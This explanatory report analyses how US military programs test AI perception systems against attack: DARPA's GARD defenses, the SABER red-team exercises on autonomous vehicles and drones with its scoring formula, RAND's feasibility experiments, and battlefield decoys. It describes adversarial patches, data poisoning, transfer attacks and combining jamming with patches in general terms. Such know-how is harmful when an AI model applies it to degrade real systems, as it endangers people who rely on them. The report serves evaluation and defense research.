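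Bruce Draper, GARD's program manager, was more cautious in *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 podcast interview by the Open Source Initiative. He did not expect anyone to find a defense that would stay perfect forever, since nobody had done so in cybersecurity. He hoped developers would adopt the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so that when a new attack appeared, someone could write a defense and everyone could install it quickly. Armory was for the people who test systems before an organization buys or uses them.

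Draper expected IBM and Two Six Technologies to maintain the two tools after DARPA's funding ended in 2024. Armory has continued only in part, because its successor does not yet cover poisoning.

GARD's first objective was to develop a theory of what makes a model defensible. Draper said in the interview that practice was still ahead of theory, with "still a long way to go". The length of an encryption key shows roughly how much security it provides, and he knew of no equivalent for AI. The program had about a year left then, so it probably ended without meeting this objective.

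No published result appears to show a GARD defense meeting the final image targets of a DFOM above 0.95 and a DIBD above 3. DARPA presumably has the scores, because its solicitation required the testbed team to deliver its test results for the defenses. DARPA's 2021 announcement and its program page describe the tools but give no defense scores.

Whether a defense met both targets would depend heavily on the baseline. In Jing and colleagues' tests with noise patches, SAC's DFOM was 1.00, which is above the first target. But LGS, an older defense that smooths areas with abrupt changes in brightness, did equally well on the same images. With LGS as the baseline, SAC's DIBD is 1.0, so it misses the second target. SAC would have met both targets with a baseline that restored less than a third of the loss, even though the attacker had not tried to get around SAC.

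## SABER's red-team exercises on autonomous vehicles and drones

In March 2025, DARPA published *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the solicitation for a new program. Unlike GARD's teams, which had built defenses for models, SABER's teams would attack complete vehicles that drive or fly themselves, outdoors, to find out how much damage an enemy could do.

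DARPA justified the program by criticizing earlier research on adversarial attacks. Its web page, *SABER*, says researchers typically had "relatively pristine control" over their tests, even the physical ones. According to the solicitation, most researchers assumed direct access to a model's inputs and full knowledge of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and "abstracted away" how an attacker would get the weights or deliver the attack. They also generally tested one input at a time, whereas a moving vehicle's camera records a patch from changing distances and angles, in varying light and weather.

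DARPA concluded that earlier work gives an upper bound on what attacks can do, and that nobody knows how close a real attacker would come to that bound. The operational risks of using AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown".

Xu and colleagues' experiment supports this criticism, because a patch like Armory's lost most of its effect once CARLA rendered it. But the earlier results set an upper bound only for the same attack under harder conditions. An enemy might also tamper with training data or interfere with a sensor, and testing a patch alone cannot measure the effect of combining these attacks. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers know of many separate weaknesses but "haven't fully explored" how an adversary could combine them.

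### Attacks on the whole system

Bastian complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had been "overly focused on the model". A military model is one part of a larger system. Sensors collect data, engineers store it and train a model on it, and the finished model goes to a vehicle, where it processes live data from more sensors. In slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), he marked eight points in this process where an enemy could interfere. GARD's tests concentrated on poisoned training data and patterns shown to the finished model. Bastian's list also includes the sensors and the links that carry their data.

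The red team, the group that plays the enemy, can use physical objects, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare (disrupting sensors or communications with directed energy such as radio signals). DARPA restricts the effect of an attack more than its method. An attack must degrade or stop the vehicle's operation by manipulating the output of its AI. The red team may hack a system to copy a model's weights if that helps with a later attack of this kind, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would reveal nothing about the AI. GARD had excluded general cybersecurity altogether.

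SABER covers discriminative models, which interpret data (for example, by detecting objects), because DARPA expects them to be widespread in military systems soon. It excludes generative AI, such as chatbots.

SABER also leaves out defenses. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the program "is not interested in defense", although the red team will give feedback to the vehicles' developers. The exercises could therefore reveal serious weaknesses without showing whether any of GARD's defenses would have prevented them.

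### Who attacks and who keeps score

DARPA divided the work among three groups:

- Contractors develop the attack techniques. DARPA expected to hire several for this, and one more to combine their techniques into a single toolkit.
- A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and university research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools.
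- Blue teams supply the vehicles. They are existing research groups that already work for DARPA or other parts of the government.

The red team consists of the contractors and the government team. The government team also measures how well the attacks worked, so the red team partly evaluates itself. DARPA had kept attacking and evaluating separate in GARD. The overlap may matter less in SABER because a vehicle's speed is easy to measure, but the score also includes the time and cost of an attack, which take more judgment to assess.

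DARPA wants the military to keep using the methods after the program ends. Bastian's slides contrast the Defense Department's six-phase process for testing cybersecurity with the lack of any equivalent for AI, and describe existing attack tools as inadequate for operational tests. The slide on those tools includes a picture from the documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library GARD had helped develop, apparently as an example of an inadequate tool.

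The intended users include US Cyber Command and the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. Bastian ultimately wants a software agent that uses information about a system to recommend which attacks to try.

### Two exercises of nine months each

DARPA planned a 24-month program, starting with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of tests on a ground vehicle, nine months on drones with rotors, and two months to finish the toolkit and documents. Each nine-month exercise would include experiments of about a week each in months one, three, six and nine.

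| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed on the way to a goal | Lower the share of missions it completes |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical camera, possibly thermal |
| Light | Ambient light and the vehicle's own | Ambient light only |
| Movement | Along the ground, on predictable paths | In three dimensions, from any direction |
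| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

DARPA wants to test existing systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. One bidder's question assumed the ground vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA program on off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this in its answer.

On the ground, the red team tries to corrupt the vehicle's perception (its estimate of its location and surroundings), which may lead the planning software to choose a slower route or stop. The drones fly reconnaissance and strike missions. Their developers are adding AI so that a drone can complete its mission even if jamming cuts off its human operator. The AI matters most during such jamming, because that is when a person would have the most difficulty taking over.

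A bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, and DARPA replied that the red team would "need to consider effects on multiple sensors". A second sensor gave no protection in Armory's radar test, but a vehicle might check its sensors against each other. For example, a flat printed pattern might fool its camera, but its lidar would still measure a flat surface.

### How much the attackers know

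The solicitation states that DARPA will not give the red team any access in advance, such as database passwords, sensor backdoors or model weights. The team must obtain any of these it wants during the exercise. This is a much weaker starting position than in Armory's white-box tests.

DARPA qualified the rule later that month, telling bidders that it would give the red team general information about each system and try "white-box, gray-box, black-box, and hidden-box levels of access". It did not define hidden-box access, but the term probably refers to transfer attacks. The government team might supply a substitute system for practice, though DARPA advised contractors to have their own.

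The two statements are compatible if the red team starts without access and DARPA gives it more information in some experiments. Comparing experiments with different levels of access would show how much secrecy protects a vehicle, which the earlier tests left largely unclear. But if DARPA publishes only an average across all levels, readers won't be able to tell whether an attack needed inside information.

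The red team also has no guarantee that its attacks will reach the model. In Armory's poisoning tests, the victim always trained on the poisoned data. A SABER bidder asked whether the blue team would do the same, and DARPA said it would test poisoned data but made "no guarantees necessarily". A blue team might discard the data or never collect it. DARPA also plans to vary how noticeable the attacks are, since an operator who spots one can respond.

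### Scoring the red team

DARPA's metric is called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If a vehicle averages 10 meters per second normally and 9 under attack, P is 0.9. T is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA will scale both to between 0 and 1, using a method it will choose after the first experiment. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in that setting. A lower P, T or C raises the score.

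The month-one experiment uses only existing tools and sets the baseline. DARPA expects ARTE to be 10% above the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

The table shows how the formula works with invented figures and weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

| Hypothetical attack on a ground vehicle | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
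| More damage, same time and cost | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.75 |
| Same damage, much faster and cheaper | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.78 |
| Vehicle stopped, at maximum time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The second and third attacks both meet the final target of 1.75, but one cuts the vehicle's speed by more than half, while the other still slows it by only a tenth, though an enemy could now use the attack more often. An ARTE score alone does not distinguish between these outcomes.

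The last row shows a flaw in the formula. Doing nothing costs nothing and takes no time, so with these weights it scores as well as stopping the vehicle at maximum expense, and better than any other attack. Evaluators would presumably reject such an entry. Bastian's slides sketch a "feasible region" for the three quantities, which may be meant to exclude extreme cases, but the sketch has no numbers.

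His slides also contradict the solicitation in places. For the drones, they label the numerator of P as the mission failure rate and the denominator as the mission success rate. Suppose drones complete 80% of their missions normally and 40% under attack. By the solicitation's definition, P is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5. By the slide's labels, it is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. P would then rise as the attack became more effective, which would lower the red team's score. The labels are probably a mistake, because the same slide defines P as the solicitation does.

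The slides call 1/ARTE a stand-in for operational security risk, but this too is backward. 1/ARTE is low when an attack is damaging, quick and cheap, which is when the risk is greatest.

The rising targets are also a weak test of the program's main hypothesis that a red team with the new tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. DARPA compares the red team's results with the same team's earlier results. By month nine, the team will have spent three more weeks in the field with the same type of vehicle, so it would probably do better even with its original tools. DARPA could separate the effect of the new tools from that of experience by having a second team keep using the old tools, but the solicitation does not mention one.

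### Mission results and detector scores

Most of GARD's patch tests scored a detector by its mAP. SABER measures whether a vehicle slows down or a drone fails its mission. These outcomes matter more to a commander, and mAP can be a poor guide to them. If a patch makes a detector miss a row of parked cars beside the road, mAP falls but the vehicle may drive on as before. A single false obstacle in the vehicle's path may stop it while hardly changing mAP. Wong and colleagues found a similar gap in simulation, where their steering patch changed the path a driving model predicted but not the path the car took.

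Average speed is also a limited measure because it favors attacks that make a vehicle cautious. An attack that hides a ditch could be far more dangerous, but it would not lower the vehicle's speed until the vehicle reached the ditch. Bastian's slides list overall vehicle safety among the things the red team can affect, but the metric does not include it separately. DARPA also told bidders that a red team's effectiveness would depend partly on decisions by a "human on-the-loop", a person who supervises the system and can step in. ARTE reflects those decisions only through their effect on the vehicle's performance.

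Mission results also take much longer to collect. A computer can score a detector on thousands of pictures in an afternoon, but a week in the field allows a limited number of runs, and weather and terrain vary between them. If a drone completed 8 of 10 missions without an attack and 5 of 10 with one, the difference could easily be due to chance. DARPA has not published how many runs it plans.

A good result for the vehicle would also be ambiguous, because the vehicle might be robust or the red team might have chosen a poor attack. Tests of published defenses have had the same problem. Mission results also do not show which component failed, so engineers would still need mAP or similar measurements to find out whether the detector, the sensors or the planning software was responsible.

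### Contracts and results so far

DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, but the earliest contracts on record are dated February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received one for $3,888,370, according to the award notice reprinted in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4,699,075, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on May 4, with Scientific Systems Company on its team. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. HigherGov's record of the BAE contract, *HR001126CE030* (2026), lists 51 bids.

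The notices for BAE and Lockheed Martin do not specify which parts of the work the companies will do. Kitware is leading the development of physical attacks. In its announcement, Kitware also promises techniques to "protect against" attacks. This seems inconsistent with DARPA's lack of interest in defenses against such attacks, but the rest of the text describes only attacks and evaluation.

BAE's contract runs for the 24 months in DARPA's plan and ends on January 31, 2028. If February 2026 was the program's first month, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. DARPA has not confirmed these dates, and Kitware's later announcement may mean the work started later.

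No results from SABER were public as of early December 2026. Neither DARPA nor the three contractors appear to have announced that an exercise has taken place.

Detailed results may never become public. Participants in the exercises need at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance, whereas it had expected to leave most GARD publications unrestricted. DARPA could probably release the percentage increases in ARTE without exposing a weakness in a particular vehicle, but readers could not tell from those percentages how much the vehicles slowed down or how many missions failed.

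## Where the scenarios departed from battlefield conditions

Until DARPA releases results from SABER, nobody outside the program can measure how well GARD's attacks would work on a battlefield. The table instead compares test and battlefield conditions one at a time and shows which way each difference probably affected the results. In the last column, "stronger" means the tests probably made attacks look stronger than they would be in the field.

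| Condition | In GARD's tests | On a battlefield | How the tests made attacks look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Often complete access to the model | Usually partial, unless the enemy steals a copy | Stronger |
| Path to the sensor | Mostly digital changes or rendered patches | Printed, built or transmitted | Stronger |
| Movement and weather | Known photographs and videos | Unpredictable distance, angle, light and weather | Stronger |
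| Sensors | One or two | Often several types | Stronger, if the system combines its sensors well |
| Objects at stake | Mostly everyday objects, people and cars | Military equipment, often camouflaged | Unclear |
| Human checks | None | Analysts or operators may review detections | Stronger for false objects, little effect for hidden ones |
| Time and cost | No deadline, few limits on computing | Limited time, labor and materials | Stronger |
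| Choice of attacks | Published methods, usually one at a time | New methods, possibly combined with hacking or jamming | Weaker |
| Definition of failure | Lower accuracy or mAP | A slower or failed mission | Either |

Counting the rows would be misleading, because a single new attack could outweigh every advantage that the tests gave to the old ones.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined several of these differences for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. AI analyzes the data from each source, software combines the results, and people review the system's reports. The enemy wants to hide the asset. The team assumed it would have to change something physical to do so, because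 an enemy who could alter data inside the US network could also launch much more destructive attacks.

RAND's "Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence" concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. It left the study of attacks that create false objects to later work, partly because its sponsor preferred that. Its conclusion therefore doesn't cover APRICOT or Dynamic APRICOT, whose patches all try to create false objects.

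### What the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how much secrecy protects a model by training a small classifier on CIFAR-10 and attacking it with Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step method. Attackers who lacked the model built a substitute from the information they had. The accuracies below are calculated from the drops given in the report. Without an attack, accuracy was 73%.

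| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and network design | 10% |
| Its network design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping the model completely secret preserved only 10 more percentage points of accuracy than exposing it completely, and the team thought accuracy in either case would be low enough to disrupt an operation. When the attacker trained the substitute model on blurred pictures, as if they came from a different camera, accuracy rose only to 20%.

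This was an easy test for the attacker, who could digitally change every pixel. CIFAR-10 pictures are also very alike, as the team noted, so the substitute may have been unusually close to the original. APRICOT's printed patches transferred much less reliably between detectors. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports a similar gap. Researchers had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but such attacks worked less well on real commercial cloud services, which the paper attributes to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. Complete access therefore makes attacks look stronger, but how much stronger varies a lot between tests.

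### Distance, movement and weather

In the most realistic part of the RAND study, a drone flying at up to 400 feet filmed a Jeep driving through dense foliage and open desert. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* apparently describes the same test. The team knew everything about the three detectors they were attacking. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route.

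Digital versions of the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Printed versions interfered with the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. The report gives no detection rates for the drone footage, so it's hard to say how well the patches worked even at low altitude.

The team estimated that hiding an object from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least as large as a football field. That estimate depends on the camera as well as the distance. A longer lens enlarges both the target and the patch in the image, so a camera sharp enough to identify a vehicle from far away would also record some of the pattern of a patch on its roof.

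Movement gives the defender more chances to detect a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of frames, video at 30 frames per second would reveal it about once every 3.3 seconds. Their report acknowledges in a note that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. They rarely would be, because consecutive frames are almost identical and a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle might instead stay hidden for a minute and then be visible for several seconds. That could still be enough for a tracker, but it is less reassuring for the defender than a detection every few seconds.

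None of Armory's documented scenarios tests the same patch in different weather. Fog would blur a patch, but it would also blur the vehicle, so bad weather might help hide the vehicle even without a patch.

### More sensors and human reviewers

A printed patch would not fool a radar or a radio receiver, so the attacker in Armory's radar test edited the radar data directly.

The RAND team instead simulated corner reflectors, which an enemy could build. A corner reflector is a three-sided metal object that sends radar pulses back toward their source and appears as a bright spot. Adding a reflector one foot wide to the center of each vehicle lowered a detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, while scattering reflectors at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector to handle reflectors, its mAP was 56%. The team expected that much larger reflectors could hide a whole scene, but a large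 bright spot would also prompt a closer look.

More sensors help only if the software combines them sensibly. The report's example is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, though nobody was attacking the car. It had a camera, radar and lidar. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the woman, who was walking a bicycle across the road, at least six times. Each change erased her previous path, so the software could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. According to the report, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

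Human reviewers also catch some attacks more easily than others. In RAND's imagined operation, people check the objects that the system reports. They would quickly dismiss a colorful poster labeled "person", although hundreds of such reports could overwhelm them. But if an attack hid a vehicle from the system, they would have nothing to check. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended that support staff watch for unusual patterns of failure.

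### Time, cost and the definition of failure

DARPA's solicitation criticized existing attacks because they "often unrealistically assume unbounded resources". Yet Armory describes all ten of its scenarios with altered inputs as "non-real time", meaning the attacker can compute the attack in advance or take as long as necessary. It lists how much computation an attack requires as a main metric for speaker identification and image classification, but not for the patch tests in CARLA. It does not measure the resources an attacker would need to print a patch, transport it and avoid capture.

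In war, the defender's speed matters too. Zhang and colleagues compared the problem to radar and radio in World War II, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the side that noticed and reacted sooner had the advantage. They argued that an adversarial attack works only until the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. This is too optimistic if the enemy can compute a new pattern for the retrained model, although the enemy would find it a burden to repaint a football field every few days.

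The usual scores can also exaggerate an attack's effect. In one of RAND's drone pictures, taken from about 100 feet, the patches made a detector draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Strict box-matching rules may count that as a miss, but an operator would still know that something was there. The scores can understate an attack's effect when the only object the detector misses is the one that matters.

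It is unclear how the choice of objects affected GARD's results. A detector for enemy equipment might be easy to fool because it had few training pictures, or hard to fool because it specialized in one vehicle. One of RAND's detectors, trained on xView's satellite images, often labeled the Jeep a building when there was no patch.

### Attacks that GARD left out

GARD favored the defenders by allowing only published attacks and excluding hacking. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker who already has network access. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defense the first line of protection against many, and probably most,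 adversarial attacks.

An enemy could also combine methods, for example by jamming a drone's radio link so that nobody can correct its mistakes and then showing the drone a patch. Electronic deception may even make a patch that fools only AI unnecessary, because it can also fool people. Zhang and colleagues point out that a transmitter can add false information anywhere in a radar image if the enemy tracks the sensor accurately enough.

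### Whether real attackers use optimized patterns

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory by searching a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". None provided evidence of an attack that used gradients, according to the team's conference slides.

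They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot fake login pages. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about half of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping images (20).

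Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that gradients were unlikely to be involved, but they could not be certain. On their slides, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample also contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed the most successful attacks, which make the detector confident that a fake page is genuine.

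Their explanation is that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers have given this little attention. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defenses that the team reviewed from leading security conferences, 27% did not mention cost at all, and only three gave a figure in money. Many use the number of queries instead, which can be a poor guide. In a 2021 contest to fool seven phishing detectors, the winning pair needed 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see what others did. A solo contestant needed 608 queries but finished in 12 days.

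Newer work has added little evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network's intrusion detector. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese for this claim, so it is not independent evidence.

All this evidence comes from ordinary crime and computer security. A criminal can send thousands of pages and needs only a few to work, but a government may have one important target and a much larger budget. The absence of reports is also weaker evidence in war, where neither side has much reason to publicize a successful attack.

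RAND's speech experiment is more relevant to the military. The team altered recordings of Mandarin speakers to confuse a system that identifies voices.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimized adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by just 10% lowered accuracy significantly, though a listener would not notice the change. But the comparison was unfair to the adversarial attack, because the team had optimized it to fool a speech transcription system instead, which it could do every time. When they sent recordings by radio, static ruined the transcription of altered and unaltered recordings alike, so the team could learn nothing about the attack itself from this trial.

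Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that other audio attacks were improving. One, FAKEBOB, succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when a loudspeaker played its audio to a microphone, although researchers usually run such tests in quiet rooms with the equipment close together.

### Decoys and disguises

Armies already have cheap ways to create false objects. In June 2023, Russian social media accounts shared a video of a drone apparently destroying a Ukrainian tank. Shevchenko's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes the Ukrainian reply, a video in which a laughing soldier points at the wreckage and says, "They've hit my wooden tank!"

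Ukraine also made wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones* reports that the Pentagon said in 2022 that all 16 launchers supplied by the United States were still working. It isn't clear how many of them the copies had saved.

A good decoy can pass checks that would expose a patch. A person reviewing the picture sees a tank, and some decoys also imitate a tank's heat and radar signature, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that cheap attack drones and weapons that recognize targets automatically make "good enough" decoys worthwhile, even against an enemy with better surveillance than Russia's.

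Simple decoys become less effective over time. Euromaidan Press, citing *The Times*, reports that Russian drones and satellites can now distinguish traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment, and that Britain has sent Ukraine lifelike flat-packed ones. But a suspected decoy can still be useful. A designer of inflatable vehicles told Forces News that decoys create doubt, especially when someone moves them.

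Russia uses the same principle in the air. It began fitting real air-to-air missiles to some of its Shahed attack drones in late 2025, and has since put fake missiles on others. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* explains that defenders must choose which drones in a swarm to shoot down first, and may waste resources on those that look most dangerous.

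These cases show what armies find worth doing, but they provide little evidence of how easily AI is fooled. The reports generally leave out whether a person or a computer identified the target, and the wooden tank probably fooled a human drone operator.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarizes a test described in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Under DARPA's Squad X program, engineers developed an AI system to detect people approaching a squad. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

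The Marines did not need to know the model's parameters, but they had apparently supplied the training data and knew that it showed people walking. Scharre warned in 2023 that the test no longer reflected what AI could do, and detectors have improved a great deal since. But GARD's metrics would not have revealed this weakness even at the time, because a defense could have a perfect DFOM on a detector that still missed a moving cardboard box.

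### Three readings of GARD's scope

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether GARD's scenarios were the right ones.

A defender of the program would say that generic scenarios suited GARD because DARPA funded it as basic research. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington research institute CSIS, DARPA's Matt Turek said that the agency typically works "very early in the research pipeline", before others adapt its tools for military use. Public data also let outsiders find flaws in the defenses, as Zheng and colleagues did with SAC. Even RAND, which was studying military operations, relied heavily on public datasets and chose its speech test partly to keep the report unclassified.

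This is a good argument for the choice of data. It is a weaker justification for the attacker's advantages, because researchers could have limited the attacker's time or tested patches on unseen photographs without using anything secret. It also depends on someone carrying out the military tests later.

Critics can argue that GARD made the scenes more realistic but kept the laboratory's assumptions about the attacker. The attacker usually knew the model and often the exact picture, had no deadline, and did not have to print anything. The strongest evidence for this view is how much weaker patches became when researchers removed some of these advantages, as in RAND's drone test and Xu and colleagues' rendered scenes. DARPA made much the same criticism of earlier research when it announced SABER. However, GARD moved beyond tiny pixel changes, and its plan added white-box attacks only in the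 final phase, as the hardest test for the defenses.

Those who favor worst-case tests argue that a capable state may steal or copy a model. RAND's figures support this argument, since an attacker with the training data and network design did almost as much damage as one with the model itself. Some systems don't need to be stolen. Apruzzese and colleagues, who want researchers to consider cost, give the example of OpenPilot, driving software with public source code. They also think it is appropriate for research to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge.

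Replacing a stolen model may not help much. Zhang and colleagues divided the training data among three models so that two could be kept in reserve. Because each model had less data, its accuracy was only 10% to 12%, even against an attacker who knew nothing about it. A single model trained on all the data was 18% accurate under the same attack.

An enemy could copy a model, lose access to the network and still print an adversarial patch months later. RAND assumed that an enemy inside the network could do something worse, but an enemy who stole a file once may not have access during a battle.

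The worst-case argument justifies giving the attacker full knowledge, but it also requires using the strongest attack available. GARD's published baseline results often come from weaker attacks. For instance, an enemy with a stolen copy of the defended system would adapt the attacks to the defense, but Armory's developers did not do this in the overhead-photograph test.
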